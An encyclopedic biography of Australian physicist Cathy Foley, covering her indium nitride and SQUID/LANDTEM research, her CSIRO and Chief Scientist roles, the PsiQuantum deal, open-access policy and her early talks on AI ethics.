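# Cathy Foley: physicist, CSIRO research leader and Australia's Chief Scientist, 2021 to 2024

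## Research on semiconductors and magnetic sensors, 1980 to 2011

Cathy Foley (born in Sydney on 10 October 1957) is an Australian physicist who served as the country's ninth Chief Scientist from January 2021 to December 2024. She spent the previous 35 years at the national science agency, where she helped build superconducting sensors that mining companies use to look for ore. She has been President of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) since January 2026, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation's entry *Foley, Catherine Patricia (Cathy)*.

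The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is the Australian government's national science agency. It runs its own laboratories and often works with companies. Australia's Chief Scientist is the government's independent adviser on science and technology, and does not work for CSIRO. CSIRO has its own Chief Scientist, a job Foley also held, from 2018 to 2020. The National Science and Technology Council advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science. The Prime Minister chairs it, and Australia's Chief Scientist is its executive officer.

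### Indium nitride

Foley went to university meaning to become a high school science teacher. Macquarie University, in Sydney, gave her an honours degree in science and a diploma of education in 1980. "But I fell in love with research," she said in Science Meets Business' *Making mineral exploration easy* (2015). Her doctorate, under the physicist Trevor Tansley, dealt with thin films of indium nitride. (The university dates it to 1985, the Encyclopedia to 1984.)

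Indium nitride is a semiconductor, and a semiconductor's uses depend largely on its band gap. Electrons in the crystal can occupy a lower band of energies, which is full, or an upper band, which is nearly empty and where they can carry a current. The band gap is the width of the range between these bands, where no electron in a perfect crystal can be. A photon with less energy than the gap passes through the crystal, while one with more can be absorbed by lifting an electron across the gap. A physicist can therefore measure the gap by shining light of rising photon energy through a thin film and noting where the film starts to absorb it.

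Tansley and Foley did this with films they had made by sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a target and the atoms settle as a thin layer on a nearby plate. In the *Journal of Applied Physics* in 1986, they reported that the gap was about 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres.

That was the accepted value for some fifteen years, although hardly anyone could make indium nitride glow red, as a material with that gap should. Wladek Walukiewicz, whose group at Berkeley tried, told Laser Focus World, in *Indium nitride bandgap energy is revealed*, "we blasted it with lasers and we applied very high pressure", but they got nothing. The group then looked at much lower energies. Wu, Walukiewicz and colleagues (2002), in *Unusual properties of the fundamental band gap of InN*, used purer crystals, which their collaborators had grown slowly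 from beams of atoms in a vacuum. The crystals began to absorb light at 0.78 electronvolts and glowed strongly at nearly the same energy, and measurements of reflected light gave a consistent result. The group saw nothing near 1.9 electronvolts. Matsuoka, Okamoto and colleagues (2002), in *Optical bandgap energy of wurtzite InN*, grew their crystals by a different method and saw emission at 0.76 electronvolts. A gap of 0.7 electronvolts corresponds to about 1,770 nanometres, which is well into the infrared.

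Researchers proposed several reasons why measurements of the older films had given such a different result. Wu and colleagues suspected oxygen, which can make up more than 10 per cent of a sputtered film and may create energy levels of its own. Matsuoka and colleagues pointed to crystal structure, since the old films were made of many small grains while the new ones were single crystals. In *Band structure parameters of the nitrides*, Wei and Carrier discussed how a great many free electrons in a film fill the bottom of the upper band, so that light has to lift other electrons higher than the true gap. These explanations can all be partly right, since oxygen also supplies free electrons.

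Tansley and Foley had also reported strong infrared absorption, in another 1986 paper, and attributed it to defects in the crystal. Wu and colleagues checked whether defects could explain the absorption in their own samples. It was so strong that it would have required more than 10²⁰ defects per cubic centimetre, and even then the edge near 2 electronvolts should still have been visible. Tansley and Foley had therefore probably detected a trace of the real gap and attributed it to defects. A rival group argued in *Mie-resonances, infrared emission and band gap of InN* that specks of metallic indium were absorbing the infrared light and that the true gap was markedly wider than 0.7 electronvolts. But metal specks do not easily explain why absorption, emission and reflection all change at the same energy, and the lower value is still accepted.

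Foley told Science Meets Business that she did "a smidgen of the early work that led to the white LED". This is perhaps a little generous, but it is much more accurate than her official biography of 2021, *Dr Cathy Foley*, which presents the research as pioneering and the white light-emitting diode (LED) used in household lamps as its best-known application. A white LED normally uses a layer of gallium nitride mixed with some indium to emit blue light, and a phosphor to turn part of that light yellow. It doesn't use pure indium nitride, which Wu and colleagues could still describe in 2002 as having been a very poor light emitter. The Macquarie value did help researchers estimate the gap of a mixture, which they did by drawing a line from gallium nitride, at 3.4 electronvolts, to indium nitride, at a supposed 1.9. But for one part indium to nine of gallium, a straight line gives 3.25 electronvolts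 with the old value for indium nitride and 3.13 with the new one, and anybody making LEDs could measure the mixture directly anyway.

### How a SQUID works

Foley joined CSIRO in 1985 as a research fellow working on magnetic materials. A year later Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that became superconducting at a far higher temperature than physicists had thought likely. In *Superconductivity at CSIRO (Sydney) 1969-2009*, her colleague Macfarlane (2011) recalled taking a paper on a related compound, yttrium barium copper oxide, to one of the few chemists in the building. Within weeks the laboratory had a ceramic that was superconducting at 90 kelvin (about −183 °C), and the story was on the front page of the *Sydney Morning Herald*. CSIRO then formed a team to look for uses, and Foley joined it.

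The use that paid off was the SQUID, or superconducting quantum interference device, a sensor for very small changes in magnetic field. Below its critical temperature a superconductor carries current with no resistance, because its electrons move in bound pairs. Bend it into a closed ring and something odd happens to the magnetic flux through the ring, meaning the field multiplied by the area. The flux can only take whole multiples of one fixed amount, the flux quantum:

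Φ₀ = h/2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ weber

Here h is Planck's constant, e is the charge of an electron, and the 2 appears because the electrons move in pairs. If the external field would put some other amount of flux through the ring, a current flows in the ring and makes up the difference.

Interrupting the ring with a barrier about a nanometre thick creates a Josephson junction. Electron pairs can tunnel through it without any voltage until the current exceeds a limit called the critical current. This limit rises and falls as the outside field changes, going through one cycle for every flux quantum. Electronics that follow the cycle closely can therefore measure a small fraction of a quantum. Macfarlane gave about a millionth as the resolution to aim for.

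The Earth's magnetic field is about 50 microtesla, so a field ten million times weaker is about 5 picotesla. A field that weak puts a flux of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ weber, or about 0.0024 of a flux quantum, through a ring with an area of one square millimetre (10⁻⁶ square metres). Good electronics can resolve a millionth of a flux quantum, which is about 2,400 times smaller.

Outdoors, movement and sudden changes in the magnetic field usually cause more trouble for a SQUID than its electronics do. If it rocks by only 20 billionths of a radian in the Earth's field, its reading moves by about a picotesla. A feedback coil normally cancels changes in the outside field to keep the SQUID at one point on its cycle, and the instrument measures the current in that coil. If the field jumps faster than the feedback can follow, the device skips one or more flux quanta and its reading is no longer valid.

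Until 1986, SQUIDs also had to be cooled with liquid helium, which was expensive and awkward to take into the bush. Niobium, the metal usually used in them, superconducts only below 9.5 kelvin, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Yttrium barium copper oxide works in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is cheap and easy to get. However, the warmer sensors are noisier because they have more random thermal motion, and the ceramic is brittle.

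Grain boundaries offer a convenient way to make Josephson junctions in a ceramic superconductor. The boundary between two crystal grains acts as a junction when they meet at an angle of more than about 10 degrees, according to *High-Tc bicrystal grain boundaries* in Physics Today. Most laboratories grew the film on a plate fused from two crystals, which confined every junction to the seam. CSIRO instead cut a small step into a single crystal of magnesium oxide and grew the film over it. The plates were fairly cheap, the junctions could go anywhere on them, and the team could vary the critical current over a 10,000-fold range by changing the angle of the step. Foley later referred to this grain boundary in the title of a talk at the Australian National University, "How a single grain boundary found billions of dollars of mineral deposits".

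### How LANDTEM finds ore

CSIRO built an ore-finding instrument, LANDTEM, around these sensors. TEM stands for transient electromagnetics, a method that geophysicists were already using with ordinary coils. They lay a square loop of wire on the ground, about 100 metres on a side, and pulse a current through it. The changing magnetic field drives eddy currents in any conductive material underground. When the current stops, the eddy currents die away, quickly in poor conductors and slowly in good ones such as massive nickel sulphide. A receiver on the surface records their fading magnetic field.

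Much of Australia has salty, conductive soil and weathered rock on top, and this layer produces eddy currents too. As CSIRO's *LANDTEM* (2014) sets out, a coil and a SQUID respond to the mixture differently. A coil produces a voltage in proportion to how fast the field is changing, whereas a SQUID measures the field itself. Suppose a field decays as

B(t) = B₀e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the decay time. Its rate of change then has the size (B₀/τ)e^(−t/τ), so a coil in effect divides every signal by its decay time. Let the ore decay over 100 milliseconds and the ground above it over 1 millisecond, with equal fields at the start. To the SQUID they begin as equals. In the coil the ore begins a hundred times weaker than the ground.

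Waiting makes the ore easier to distinguish from the ground with both instruments, but sooner with the SQUID. After 5 milliseconds, the ground's field has dropped to less than 1 per cent of its starting value, while the ore's has barely changed. The ore's signal is then about 140 times stronger than the ground's in the SQUID's reading, but only 1.4 times stronger in the coil's. The field from real soil does not fade quite this regularly. Later, the ground's signal is negligible in both readings, but by then the coil's signal from the ore may be too weak to detect above the noise.

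A coil does have its advantages. It suffers less from wind and from power lines than a SQUID does, though more from distant lightning.

### Trials in Australia and Canada

BHP, the Australian mining and steel company, first worked with CSIRO on using superconducting sensors to find flaws in steel. According to Mining Technology, nobody discussed using them for mining until BHP's geophysicists heard about the project. Trials began in December 1992. Foley, Leslie and colleagues (1999), in *Field trials using HTS SQUID magnetometers for ground-based and airborne geophysical applications*, reported ten trials, mostly in remote places and at temperatures from −16 to +40 °C. One, in 1993, was over BHP's Cannington silver deposit in Queensland. Later trials were airborne. Foley, Leslie and Binks (2006), in *A history of the CSIRO's development of high temperature superconducting rf SQUIDs*, wrote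 that the collaboration with BHP ended in 1998, after a series of airborne trials.

On 10 September 1999 the group also tested a different instrument over the Tallawang magnetite deposit in New South Wales. This one needed no transmitter. Two SQUIDs, 300 millimetres apart on a Pyrex rod, measured how the magnetite distorted the Earth's own field. The measurement is difficult because the result is a small difference between two large numbers, and tilting one SQUID by 3.7 seconds of arc is enough to put it out by 1 per cent. Foley, Tilbrook and colleagues (2001), in *Geophysical Exploration using Magnetic Gradiometry based on HTS SQUIDs*, called the trial a success. They measured noise of 0.16 to 0.3 nanotesla per metre, against 0.1 to 0.5 for a standard instrument using caesium vapour. The new instrument appears to have roughly matched the standard one rather than improved on it, though this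 was a first attempt.

LANDTEM became a commercial product thanks to Falconbridge, a Canadian nickel miner that approached CSIRO in 1999. At its Raglan mine, in the far north of Quebec, the ore lies in small, rich lenses, and no survey from the surface or the air had detected one deeper than 100 metres. Osmond, Watts and colleagues (2002), in *Finding nickel from the B field at Raglan*, reported the results of replacing the coil in a commercial system with a prototype CSIRO SQUID.

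They began over the 1040 lens, which holds 1.2 million tonnes of sulphide at depths of 100 to 200 metres. With the transmitter cycling 15 times a second, the SQUID did little better than the coil. Each switch-off lasts a quarter of a cycle, which at that rate left only 17 milliseconds to record the signal before the next pulse. At 5 cycles a second, the SQUID picked up a faint, slower signal, possibly from the deeper part of the lens. But a single reading now took about half an hour, and the equipment maker, Crone Geophysics, had to build a receiver that could record up to 16 times faster.

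The team then surveyed a smaller lens, Lower Tripod, which is 120 to 180 metres down. At 5 cycles a second, the SQUID showed a faint anomaly directly over the ore where the coil showed none. At 1.67 cycles a second, the SQUID's anomaly was clear and lasted out to 150 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the sensor could do what CSIRO had hoped, although the geologists already knew where both lenses were, so the trials found no new ore. The team also did not run the coil at 1.67 cycles a second, where the SQUID did best, so the two sensors cannot be compared directly at that rate.

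Falconbridge then rented a ruggedised version. CSIRO licensed a small Australian firm, Outer-Rim Developments, to manufacture the system, but kept supplying the SQUIDs itself. One of the firm's subcontractors worked in CSIRO's laboratory for some months. By the time of the 2006 history, CSIRO's systems had operated on three continents.

CSIRO's SQUID was less sensitive than a German design that ran in liquid helium and was backed by the mining group Anglo American. In 2004 Anglo American's geophysicists tested the two sensors alongside a fluxgate, a conventional magnetic sensor. Le Roux and Macnae (2007), in *SQUID sensors for EM systems*, reported that all three recorded the same signal, but that the helium-cooled sensor was far quieter than CSIRO's, which was quieter than the fluxgate. They also said that helium had caused no trouble in the field, as long as enough was ordered in time.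 The test was hardly neutral, because Le Roux worked for Anglo American, which held exclusive mining rights to the German sensor. But the physics also suggests that the helium-cooled sensor would be quieter, so the case for CSIRO's rests on convenience.

### Foley's part in it

A. H. Silver and J. E. Zimmerman worked out the principle of SQUID magnetometers in the 1960s, and Ian Harvey, at CSIRO, demonstrated the first ceramic SQUID in Australia. Macfarlane listed Foley among several people who gave valuable experimental support to the early work on the ceramics, from 1986 to 1991. He credited Nick Savvides with the process for making the films, and Keith Leslie, Rex Binks and others with the tough, cheap flasks of liquid nitrogen that let people without laboratory training use the sensors outdoors.

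Her larger role came afterwards. She was acting leader of CSIRO's superconducting sensors project from 1995, then led its superconducting devices project from 1996 to 2009, a period that included the end of the BHP work, the Raglan trials and the licence. She helped develop the step-edge junction and is first author on the main papers about the trials. Research Career's *CSIRO wins major award for mining tool* credits her with leading the initial development and commercialisation. Part of that work was selling the technology, and she told Mining Technology that "it took a lot of convincing of the industry." Leslie, an electronics specialist, turned the sensors into instruments that a survey crew could use, and Osmond and colleagues thanked her and Foley together.

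Leslie, Foley and their colleagues won the CSIRO Medal for Research Achievement in 2007. They later won a mining industry prize from the Australasian Institute of Mining and Metallurgy. Research Career calls it the 2010 award, while the Encyclopedia lists it under 2011.

### The $6 billion figure

Foley's 2021 biography also claims that LANDTEM "has led to mineral discoveries worth more than $6 billion". The figure dates back at least to the mining prize, when Research Career reported that ten systems on four continents had helped to unearth deposits worth around $6 billion. A Mining Technology feature based on an interview with Foley described about $6 billion of "previously undiscovered" ore and compared this with a development cost of $4 million.

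Other sources give different totals. Wilkinson wrote on CSIRO's blog of finds worth up to a billion dollars. Science Meets Business reported A$10 billion worldwide in 2015, including A$4 billion in Australia, and CSIRO's *Quantum computing and mining* quotes similar figures from the government's 2023 National Quantum Strategy. A total might well grow as companies find more ore or as metal prices rise. But neither the biography nor the two trade articles with the $6 billion figure say who calculated it, list the deposits, or give the metal prices used. The figure appears to be the value of metal in the ground, before mining costs, and is certainly not LANDTEM's earnings.

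There is also some doubt about what counts as a discovery. Monash University's *Dr Cathy Foley* uses the phrase "discoveries and delineation", and delineation means mapping the extent of ore that a company may already know about. If CSIRO included known ore, the Raglan mine alone could account for the whole $6 billion. Osmond and colleagues gave its reserves as 19.5 million tonnes at 2.87 per cent nickel, or about 560,000 tonnes of metal. That would be worth $6 billion at US$11,000 a tonne, a price nickel has often exceeded. Falconbridge had found much of this ore before any SQUID arrived. Nobody has shown that CSIRO included it, but the possibility cannot be ruled out without a list of deposits.

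The claim about costs has also become broader. Mining Technology reported that one company in northern Quebec had cut its exploration costs by 30 per cent, and by 2023 CSIRO was writing that LANDTEM had reduced "companies' exploration costs by nearly a third".

Xstrata Nickel bought three LANDTEM systems, and in 2022 Legend Mining announced that LANDTEM had helped it detect prospective nickel deposits in Western Australia. Foley's current biography on the Australian Chief Scientist's website still lists LANDTEM as her team's most successful application, but it leaves out the dollar figure.

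## Science leadership, women in science and the Chief Scientist's term, 2003 to 2024

While running the superconducting devices project, Foley also held senior positions in organisations representing Australian scientists. She became treasurer of the Australian Institute of Physics in 2001 and was its President in 2007 and 2008. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation lists her as President of the Federation of Australian Scientific and Technological Societies, which lobbied governments on behalf of scientists, from 2009 to 2011. She already had some experience speaking to people outside science from her weekly science spot on ABC local radio in Sydney, which ran from 1988 to 1993.

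CSIRO made her chief of its materials science and engineering division in 2010. In a 2022 speech, *Realising success in the emerging industries*, she recalled that it had 800 staff at its peak and a budget of A$120 million. The government then cut CSIRO's funding, by a fifth according to her, and much of the cut fell on her division. Many of her staff lost their jobs. She kept her job but lost the division, and admitted that for a while she "wallowed in [her] misery". She then had time to plan, and she traces CSIRO's Future Science Platforms, a set of long-range research programmes, to that period. In August 2018 she became CSIRO's first dedicated Chief Scientist.

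Scott Morrison's government chose her as Australia's Chief Scientist in November 2020. She was the second woman in the post, after the astronomer Penny Sackett, and her term was to last three years, according to SBS News' *Physicist Cathy Foley appointed Australia's next chief scientist* (2020). Ed Husic, the industry and science minister in the Labor government that followed, extended her term by 12 months, to 31 December 2024. She told Durrani (2023), in *Ask me anything*, that as chief scientist her "only lever is influence".

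Foley received the Public Service Medal in 2003 for her physics research, for promoting science to the public and for being a role model for women in science. She became an Officer of the Order of Australia in 2020, for service to research, to professional scientific organisations and to the advancement of women in physics. In 2021, CSIRO awarded her its medal for lifetime achievement for her SQUID work, a national roadmap for quantum technology and her advocacy for science.

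### Women in science

Foley's mother was an architect with the New South Wales railways and designed a terrazzo map of Australia that is still in the floor of Sydney's Central Station. She had to give up her job when she started having children, because the public service did not then employ mothers, so she set up her own practice. Foley recalled in Women's Agenda's *‘Never lose your love for experimentation’* that she therefore always expected to work, though not as a scientist. Heather Adamson, one of her professors at Macquarie, told her that she was not going to be a teacher and would take a first-class degree and a doctorate.

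Foley told The Canberra Times that CSIRO "just wasn't set up for having women in the workforce" when she arrived. A sales representative who watched her install a machine said he had never seen a woman use a screwdriver. When she went on maternity leave, her replacement refused to give the job back. She could find few senior women who had taken parental leave and could advise her on how to manage it. She also described "micro-inequalities", small slights based on people's assumptions about her. But the job was flexible enough for her to help with reading at her children's school, and she thinks CSIRO has improved greatly since.

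Foley argues that scientific careers reward uninterrupted output, which women with children are less able to provide. In *Science project* (2022), an interview for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, she called for longer contracts and for judging success by the quality of research instead of the number of papers. A researcher on a two-year contract who takes nine months of leave has 15 months left to produce the papers her next contract depends on. Foley also wanted science graduates to know more about careers outside universities. She told engineering employers to compare the pay and seniority of their male and female staff and ask why any gap existed. "This isn't charity," she said, because she believed the employers' success depended on it.

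As Chief Scientist, she took part in the STEM Champions of Change, a group of leaders working on gender equality in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). She also worked with the National Science and Technology Council on a project about STEM careers.

Women's share of university STEM course completions stayed at 39 per cent from 2021 to 2024, against 38 per cent more than a decade earlier. Foley quoted these figures, from the government's STEM Equity Monitor, in an August 2026 article, *Before I was Australia’s chief scientist, I nearly dropped out*. At that rate of increase, women would reach half of completions in about a century. The number of women graduating can rise while their share stays flat, so the programmes of the past decade may have achieved something, but they have not closed the gap. Some fields are much more uneven than the average. Foley wrote that men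 make up nine in ten graduates in electrical and electronic engineering, her own area.

After discussing recruitment, the article considered how to keep women in science. Foley wrote that at university she had doubted whether she could finish her degree, and that colleagues and mentors had got her through. Elevate, ATSE's scholarship scheme for women and non-binary students, aims to provide such support formally through money, mentoring and help with wellbeing. It has supported more than 500 people since 2023. Foley reported that 96 per cent stay in their courses and that the drop-out rate is three and a half times lower than the national average, which implies a national rate of about 14 per cent.

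This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than she suggested. Elevate has had more than 3,500 undergraduate applications, so it can choose students who were likely to finish anyway. Comparing its scholars with applicants who narrowly missed out would be a fairer test. As ATSE's President, Foley also had an interest in the result, and her article urged the government to continue the funding.

### Quantum technology and PsiQuantum

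At the start of her term Foley named four priorities: open access to research, digital capability, STEM education and diversity. By the end she was listing research assessment, open access, research infrastructure and Indigenous knowledge. Her largest controversy as Chief Scientist was over quantum technology, which was on neither list.

In an ordinary computer, each bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both, and for some problems a large enough machine should be far faster than any conventional one. Qubits are easily disturbed, so a useful machine has to be fault-tolerant, which means spreading each piece of information over many qubits and correcting errors as it runs.

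In November 2021 the Morrison government put Foley in charge of the National Committee on Quantum, set up to develop a national strategy. The Prime Minister's office then predicted $4 billion in economic value and 16,000 jobs by 2040. Labor adopted a National Quantum Strategy in 2023. It followed this with up to $36 million in grants for firms applying quantum technology to practical problems and up to $18.5 million for a centre to help the industry grow.

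The federal and Queensland governments announced a much larger investment on 30 April 2024. Each would put $470 million, in loans and shares, into PsiQuantum, a Californian company with two Australians among its founders. The company planned to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer in Brisbane, using single photons as qubits, and to have the site running by the end of 2027.

Foley was a technical adviser on the PsiQuantum deal. Documents that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released under freedom of information law include her own account of her role. She wrote a brief assessment of the company in August 2022, commented on its technical material in February 2023, and in July joined the Technical Advisory Group, whose other members came from CSIRO, Defence and two government departments. The group assessed whether the company's plan was technically feasible, and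 her expertise in thin films and single-photon detectors was relevant. She attended five of its meetings. She was on leave when the group met PsiQuantum, so she met the company separately. She was not responsible for the commercial terms, and ministers made the decision.

Foley was sceptical of the PsiQuantum deal at first. InnovationAus' *‘Salesman push’* reported on emails that the government had to give the Senate in October 2024. In November 2022, Foley had advised that it was "too early to say" which type of quantum computer was best, and she later recalled giving the company "a pretty hard time". The advisory group then found that PsiQuantum's documents did not contain enough detail to check its claims. Two government scientists spent two days at its American site in October 2023 and were satisfied. That December, Foley wrote to a senior official that she now supported the deal, which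 she called "a high risk, high return venture".

In public she sounded more certain. She said in the Australian Financial Review's *‘Country mile ahead’* (2024) that PsiQuantum was "a country mile ahead", and her prepared statement of May 2024 described its technology as "proven", although the company had yet to build a useful quantum computer. *Australia raises eyebrows by splashing A$1bn into US quantum computing start-up PsiQuantum*, in Physics World, quoted the physicist Chao-Yang Lu, who saw "no technologically feasible pathway" to the promised machine. The government still relied on her support. In *PsiQuantum research, education and funding*, a speech to parliament, the government member Smith quoted the favourable part of her email as her "ultimate conclusion", in a passage that left out the words about risk.

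Foley's "country mile" comparison with other companies is also open to question, because it rested on a long examination of PsiQuantum and a very short one of its rivals. The department had been negotiating with PsiQuantum for months before it invited 21 other firms to show what they could build. Officials dismissed all five rival proposals in ten days, without visiting any of those firms' sites. Foley did not sit on the panel that ruled them out, but her advisory group looked over the list of firms, helped with the technical criteria and reviewed the panel's assessment. InnovationAus' *PsiQuantum deal cleared despite market testing gaps* reported in 2025 that the consultants McGrathNicol had later reviewed the process for the department and found it "appropriate", though with concerns about the market testing.

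The Australian, in *Grilling over secretive quantum computer bet* (2024), pointed out that Husic, who championed the investment, had extended Foley's term in December 2023. Her spokeswoman called any connection "erroneous", and the newspaper offered no evidence of one.

### Open access to research

Foley spent most of her term on open access to research, which two ministers, one from each side of politics, asked her to pursue. A journal article typically costs about $50 for a reader without a subscription, and 63 per cent of the articles published by Australian authors over 15 years were behind a paywall. University staff rarely notice the charges because their libraries pay them, but family doctors, teachers and small firms do notice. A policy researcher at The Smith Family, a children's charity, said at one of Foley's webinars that she could not justify paying $130 for an article that might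 turn out to be useless.

Governments usually deal with this by requiring researchers to publish openly or to put a free copy in a university repository. Foley objected that Australians contribute to only about 4 per cent of the world's articles, so even perfect compliance would leave Australian readers unable to read most of the rest. Her alternative, set out in the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Advice on open access models* (2024), extended the "read and publish" agreements that universities already had. Under these agreements, a university pays a publisher one fee so that its staff can read the publisher's journals and the articles they publish there are free to everybody.

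In Foley's "public access model", a government body would negotiate these agreements for the whole country. Anyone in Australia could read the publishers' full catalogues, including old articles, and new articles led by Australian researchers would be free to read worldwide. In her first version, readers would log in through myGov, the government's online account. She later preferred to have publishers recognise Australian internet addresses, so that readers could open an article directly from a search result. Agreements with 20 publishers would cover about 86 per cent of Australian-authored articles.

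Her office compared the model with three alternatives:

| Model | Annual cost ($ million) | New Australian-led articles free to the world | Residents over 15 able to read paywalled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 331–452 | over 96% | over 90% |
| Repositories | 364–371 | 43–47% | 7% |
| Funders require open publication | 363 | 49–55% | 7% |
| No change | 362 | 43% | 7% |

The last column shows who could read the articles, not how many people would read them. The 90 per cent is the share of people over 15 with a myGov account.

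The low cost estimate assumes that publishers would accept $303 million a year, about what they were already getting in subscriptions. The high one adds a 20 per cent premium for the larger readership. Computer systems, administration and the existing repositories make up the rest. These estimates left out a lot of spending. The Office of the Chief Scientist's *Additional advice on open access* (2025) raised the estimate for publishers alone to as much as $575 million, mainly because it put the fees that authors pay to make individual articles free at up to $200 million, rather than $14.5 million.

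Foley's office presented the $575 million as money that Australia was already spending and could redirect, for instance by taking about 0.07 per cent from every department's budget. This is only partly right, because the $200 million covers every article with an Australian author, including some for which a foreign co-author paid, and the Australian government cannot redirect a foreign university's money. The office did suggest covering only articles whose corresponding author was based in Australia, which would reduce the cost.

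The economic benefits are even harder to estimate. The consultants EY estimated that the model could add up to $2.3 billion to GDP and create up to 1,000 jobs over eight years. They assumed that if, for example, 3 per cent of firms in an industry found lack of access to journals a barrier to innovation, removing that barrier would raise the industry's research spending by 3 per cent. But firms may have other reasons for not doing research. The Office of the Chief Scientist itself warned that this kind of modelling might not suit such a small policy change.

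The strongest opposition came from people who had campaigned for open access for years. The Council of Australian University Librarians (CAUL) rejected the model in a statement, *Australia needs a multi-faceted open access strategy*, on the day of Foley's public webinar in September 2024. The council's director, Jane Angel, told Times Higher Education, in *Mixed reactions to radical Australian open access proposal* (2024), that a national subscription was not open access because readers elsewhere would still face the paywall. She also said it would "entrench" a business in which publishers make large profits from the unpaid work of academics. Nick Fisk, a research administrator at UNSW Sydney, thought the librarians were making "the perfect the enemy of the good", though he worried that a later government could cut the budget.

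Foley replied that the librarians' preferred methods could open up only Australian research, and that publishers usefully organise peer review and correct the record. She had a good point about Australian readers, who would gain far more from her plan than from repositories. The critics had a stronger argument about price. In *Free research access for all to cost Australia*, Gregory predicted steep increases once the first agreements ran out. Foley compared her model to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, through which the government negotiates medicine prices for the whole country. However, a government can often switch to a competing drug, whereas nobody else sells the same article. A minister would also find it awkward to cut off access that the whole country had got used to.

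Husic's office was still consulting in October 2024. Foley passed her further advice to a government review of research and development. The review published its final report, *Ambitious Australia* (2026), in March 2026 with 20 recommendations. Ayres, who was the minister by then, promised only that the government would consider them carefully.

### Research assessment and Indigenous knowledge

Foley wanted to change how universities and funders judge researchers. In her last major speech as Chief Scientist, the *Ralph Slatyer Address on Science and Society*, she argued that counting papers and citations encourages scientists to fight over first authorship and compete with colleagues they ought to be helping. She said it also disadvantages anyone who has spent time in industry or looking after children. She wanted assessors to give credit for that time, and for curiosity, collegiality and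 new ideas.

Few scientists would defend paper-counting as a good measure of quality, but it survives largely because it is quick and looks objective. Assessors who have to judge curiosity or collegiality need more time, and they may favour people like themselves, which could hurt the researchers Foley hoped to help. She did not address this in the speech, and with weeks of her term left she was still promising a report on the subject. The librarians' council had also called for changes to research assessment, as part of the wider strategy it wanted in place of her open-access plan.

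She made more progress on Indigenous knowledge. Foley regards the knowledge Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples have gained over 65,000 years as part of Australia's research system. She had earlier cited the stone fish traps at Brewarrina, in New South Wales, as an example of their engineering. In 2023 she led a national consultation on the government's science priorities, and the new priorities included Indigenous knowledge systems. The National Science and Technology Council was to help put this into practice, with advice from Reuben Bolt, its first Indigenous member. The Prime Minister's Prizes for Science were to gain an Indigenous category in 2025.

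A government can adopt prizes and priorities fairly easily. Foley called Indigenous knowledge a "comparative advantage" that could drive innovation, which raises the question of who would own and profit from the results. She said the work should be "Indigenous led", but did not explain how communities would control the use of the knowledge they shared.

### The final address

Foley gave the Slatyer address on 25 November 2024 at the National Press Club in Canberra, where she had made her first major speech as Chief Scientist. As a child she used to take hairdryers and crystal radios apart, not always putting them back together correctly, and she described her term as doing much the same with the research system. She did not think the system was broken, but she listed many faults, among them too little investment in research, PhD scholarships below the minimum wage, weak links between universities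 and industry, and a national habit of criticising new ideas instead of trying them. She was proudest of what she had achieved by bringing people together, and said the "convening power" of the office had surprised her.

She also told the audience that her work on nitride semiconductors had "led to the invention of white-light LEDs". This overstates the work's role in the invention, as her official biography had also done.

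Foley spent most of the speech appealing for patience. She gave the example of a 1980s grant scheme for industrial research, which had paid for CSIRO's early work with BHP. The team's first SQUID device for steel could find holes a centimetre wide, and "you don't need a quantum device to see it", she joked. The government closed the scheme after five years, which she called a waste. But LANDTEM went ahead without it because mining companies were willing to pay for the trials. Any harm from the closure was probably to projects that never started, and she did not name any.

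## How AI entered the Chief Scientist's work, 2021 to June 2023

The four priorities Foley announced at the start of her term did not include AI by name, though it fits under one of them, digital capability. Her predecessor, Alan Finkel, had already spoken about the ethics of AI. Foley's successor later recalled that Finkel had spoken at the launch of the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, shortly before the pandemic, and had urged careful thought about human rights. Foley spoke to the same centre by video from her home in Sydney on 21 October 2021.

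### The right to be me

In this oration, *My right to be me*, Foley called herself an advocate of AI and said it had helped researchers track the virus and find vaccines faster during the pandemic. She worried about companies and governments using AI to predict how people will behave and then treating them accordingly. She said she would happily let her doctor see data from a fitness app, but would be "appalled" if an insurer got it. With social media, she said, "we didn't get the checks and balances in place first", and she expected AI to amplify the dangers.

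The title refers to the way such predictions work. A bank cannot know whether a particular customer will repay a loan, so its model estimates the risk from the records of similar customers. If 20 per cent of earlier borrowers of the same age, income and suburb defaulted, the model assigns the customer a 20 per cent risk. The customer pays a higher interest rate as a result, although four out of five similar borrowers repaid. Foley wanted to be treated as herself, "not the average or most likely version of me". She cited Australian Human Rights Commission work on lending, which suggested that women, Indigenous people and young people would suffer most from models trained on old and incomplete records.

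Foley did not mention that this right conflicts with privacy. A model can usually represent a person more accurately only by using more information about them, such as the fitness data that Foley wanted to keep from insurers.

Foley was "frankly horrified" that employers were using AI to conduct job interviews, as opposed to sorting applications. She argued that they would use it mostly for lower-skilled jobs, while well-off people would go on finding work through personal contacts. She was much less sure about software that predicts who will reoffend in domestic violence cases. She had read a study suggesting that machine learning might do this better than people, which could let police step in early, but she did not know whether anyone could deal with the bias satisfactorily. She did not ask whether interview software was any worse than human interviewers, which would have been worth doing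 because they have prejudices too.

Foley proposed three principles: a more diverse digital workforce, transparency about algorithms and their data, and accountability. Accountability is especially difficult with deep learning, in which a many-layered network finds its own patterns in data, and even its developers cannot easily tell why it gave a particular answer. Foley wanted to hear more about auditing algorithms and making companies disclose their assumptions. She admitted that principles were the easy part, and called the tools to apply them "the next frontier".

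### Singapore and Davos

Foley spoke about public trust again in June 2022, in a video talk to ATxSG, a technology conference in Singapore. Wodecki (2022) reported in *ATxSG 2022* that she wanted people to be able to understand how AI systems reach their decisions. She thought large technology firms held "an extraordinary amount of power" because of the data they could collect, and that governments would need to regulate to make competition fairer. But she wanted any law to leave room for innovation. She suggested giving consumers more control over their data and called for countries to cooperate on rules.

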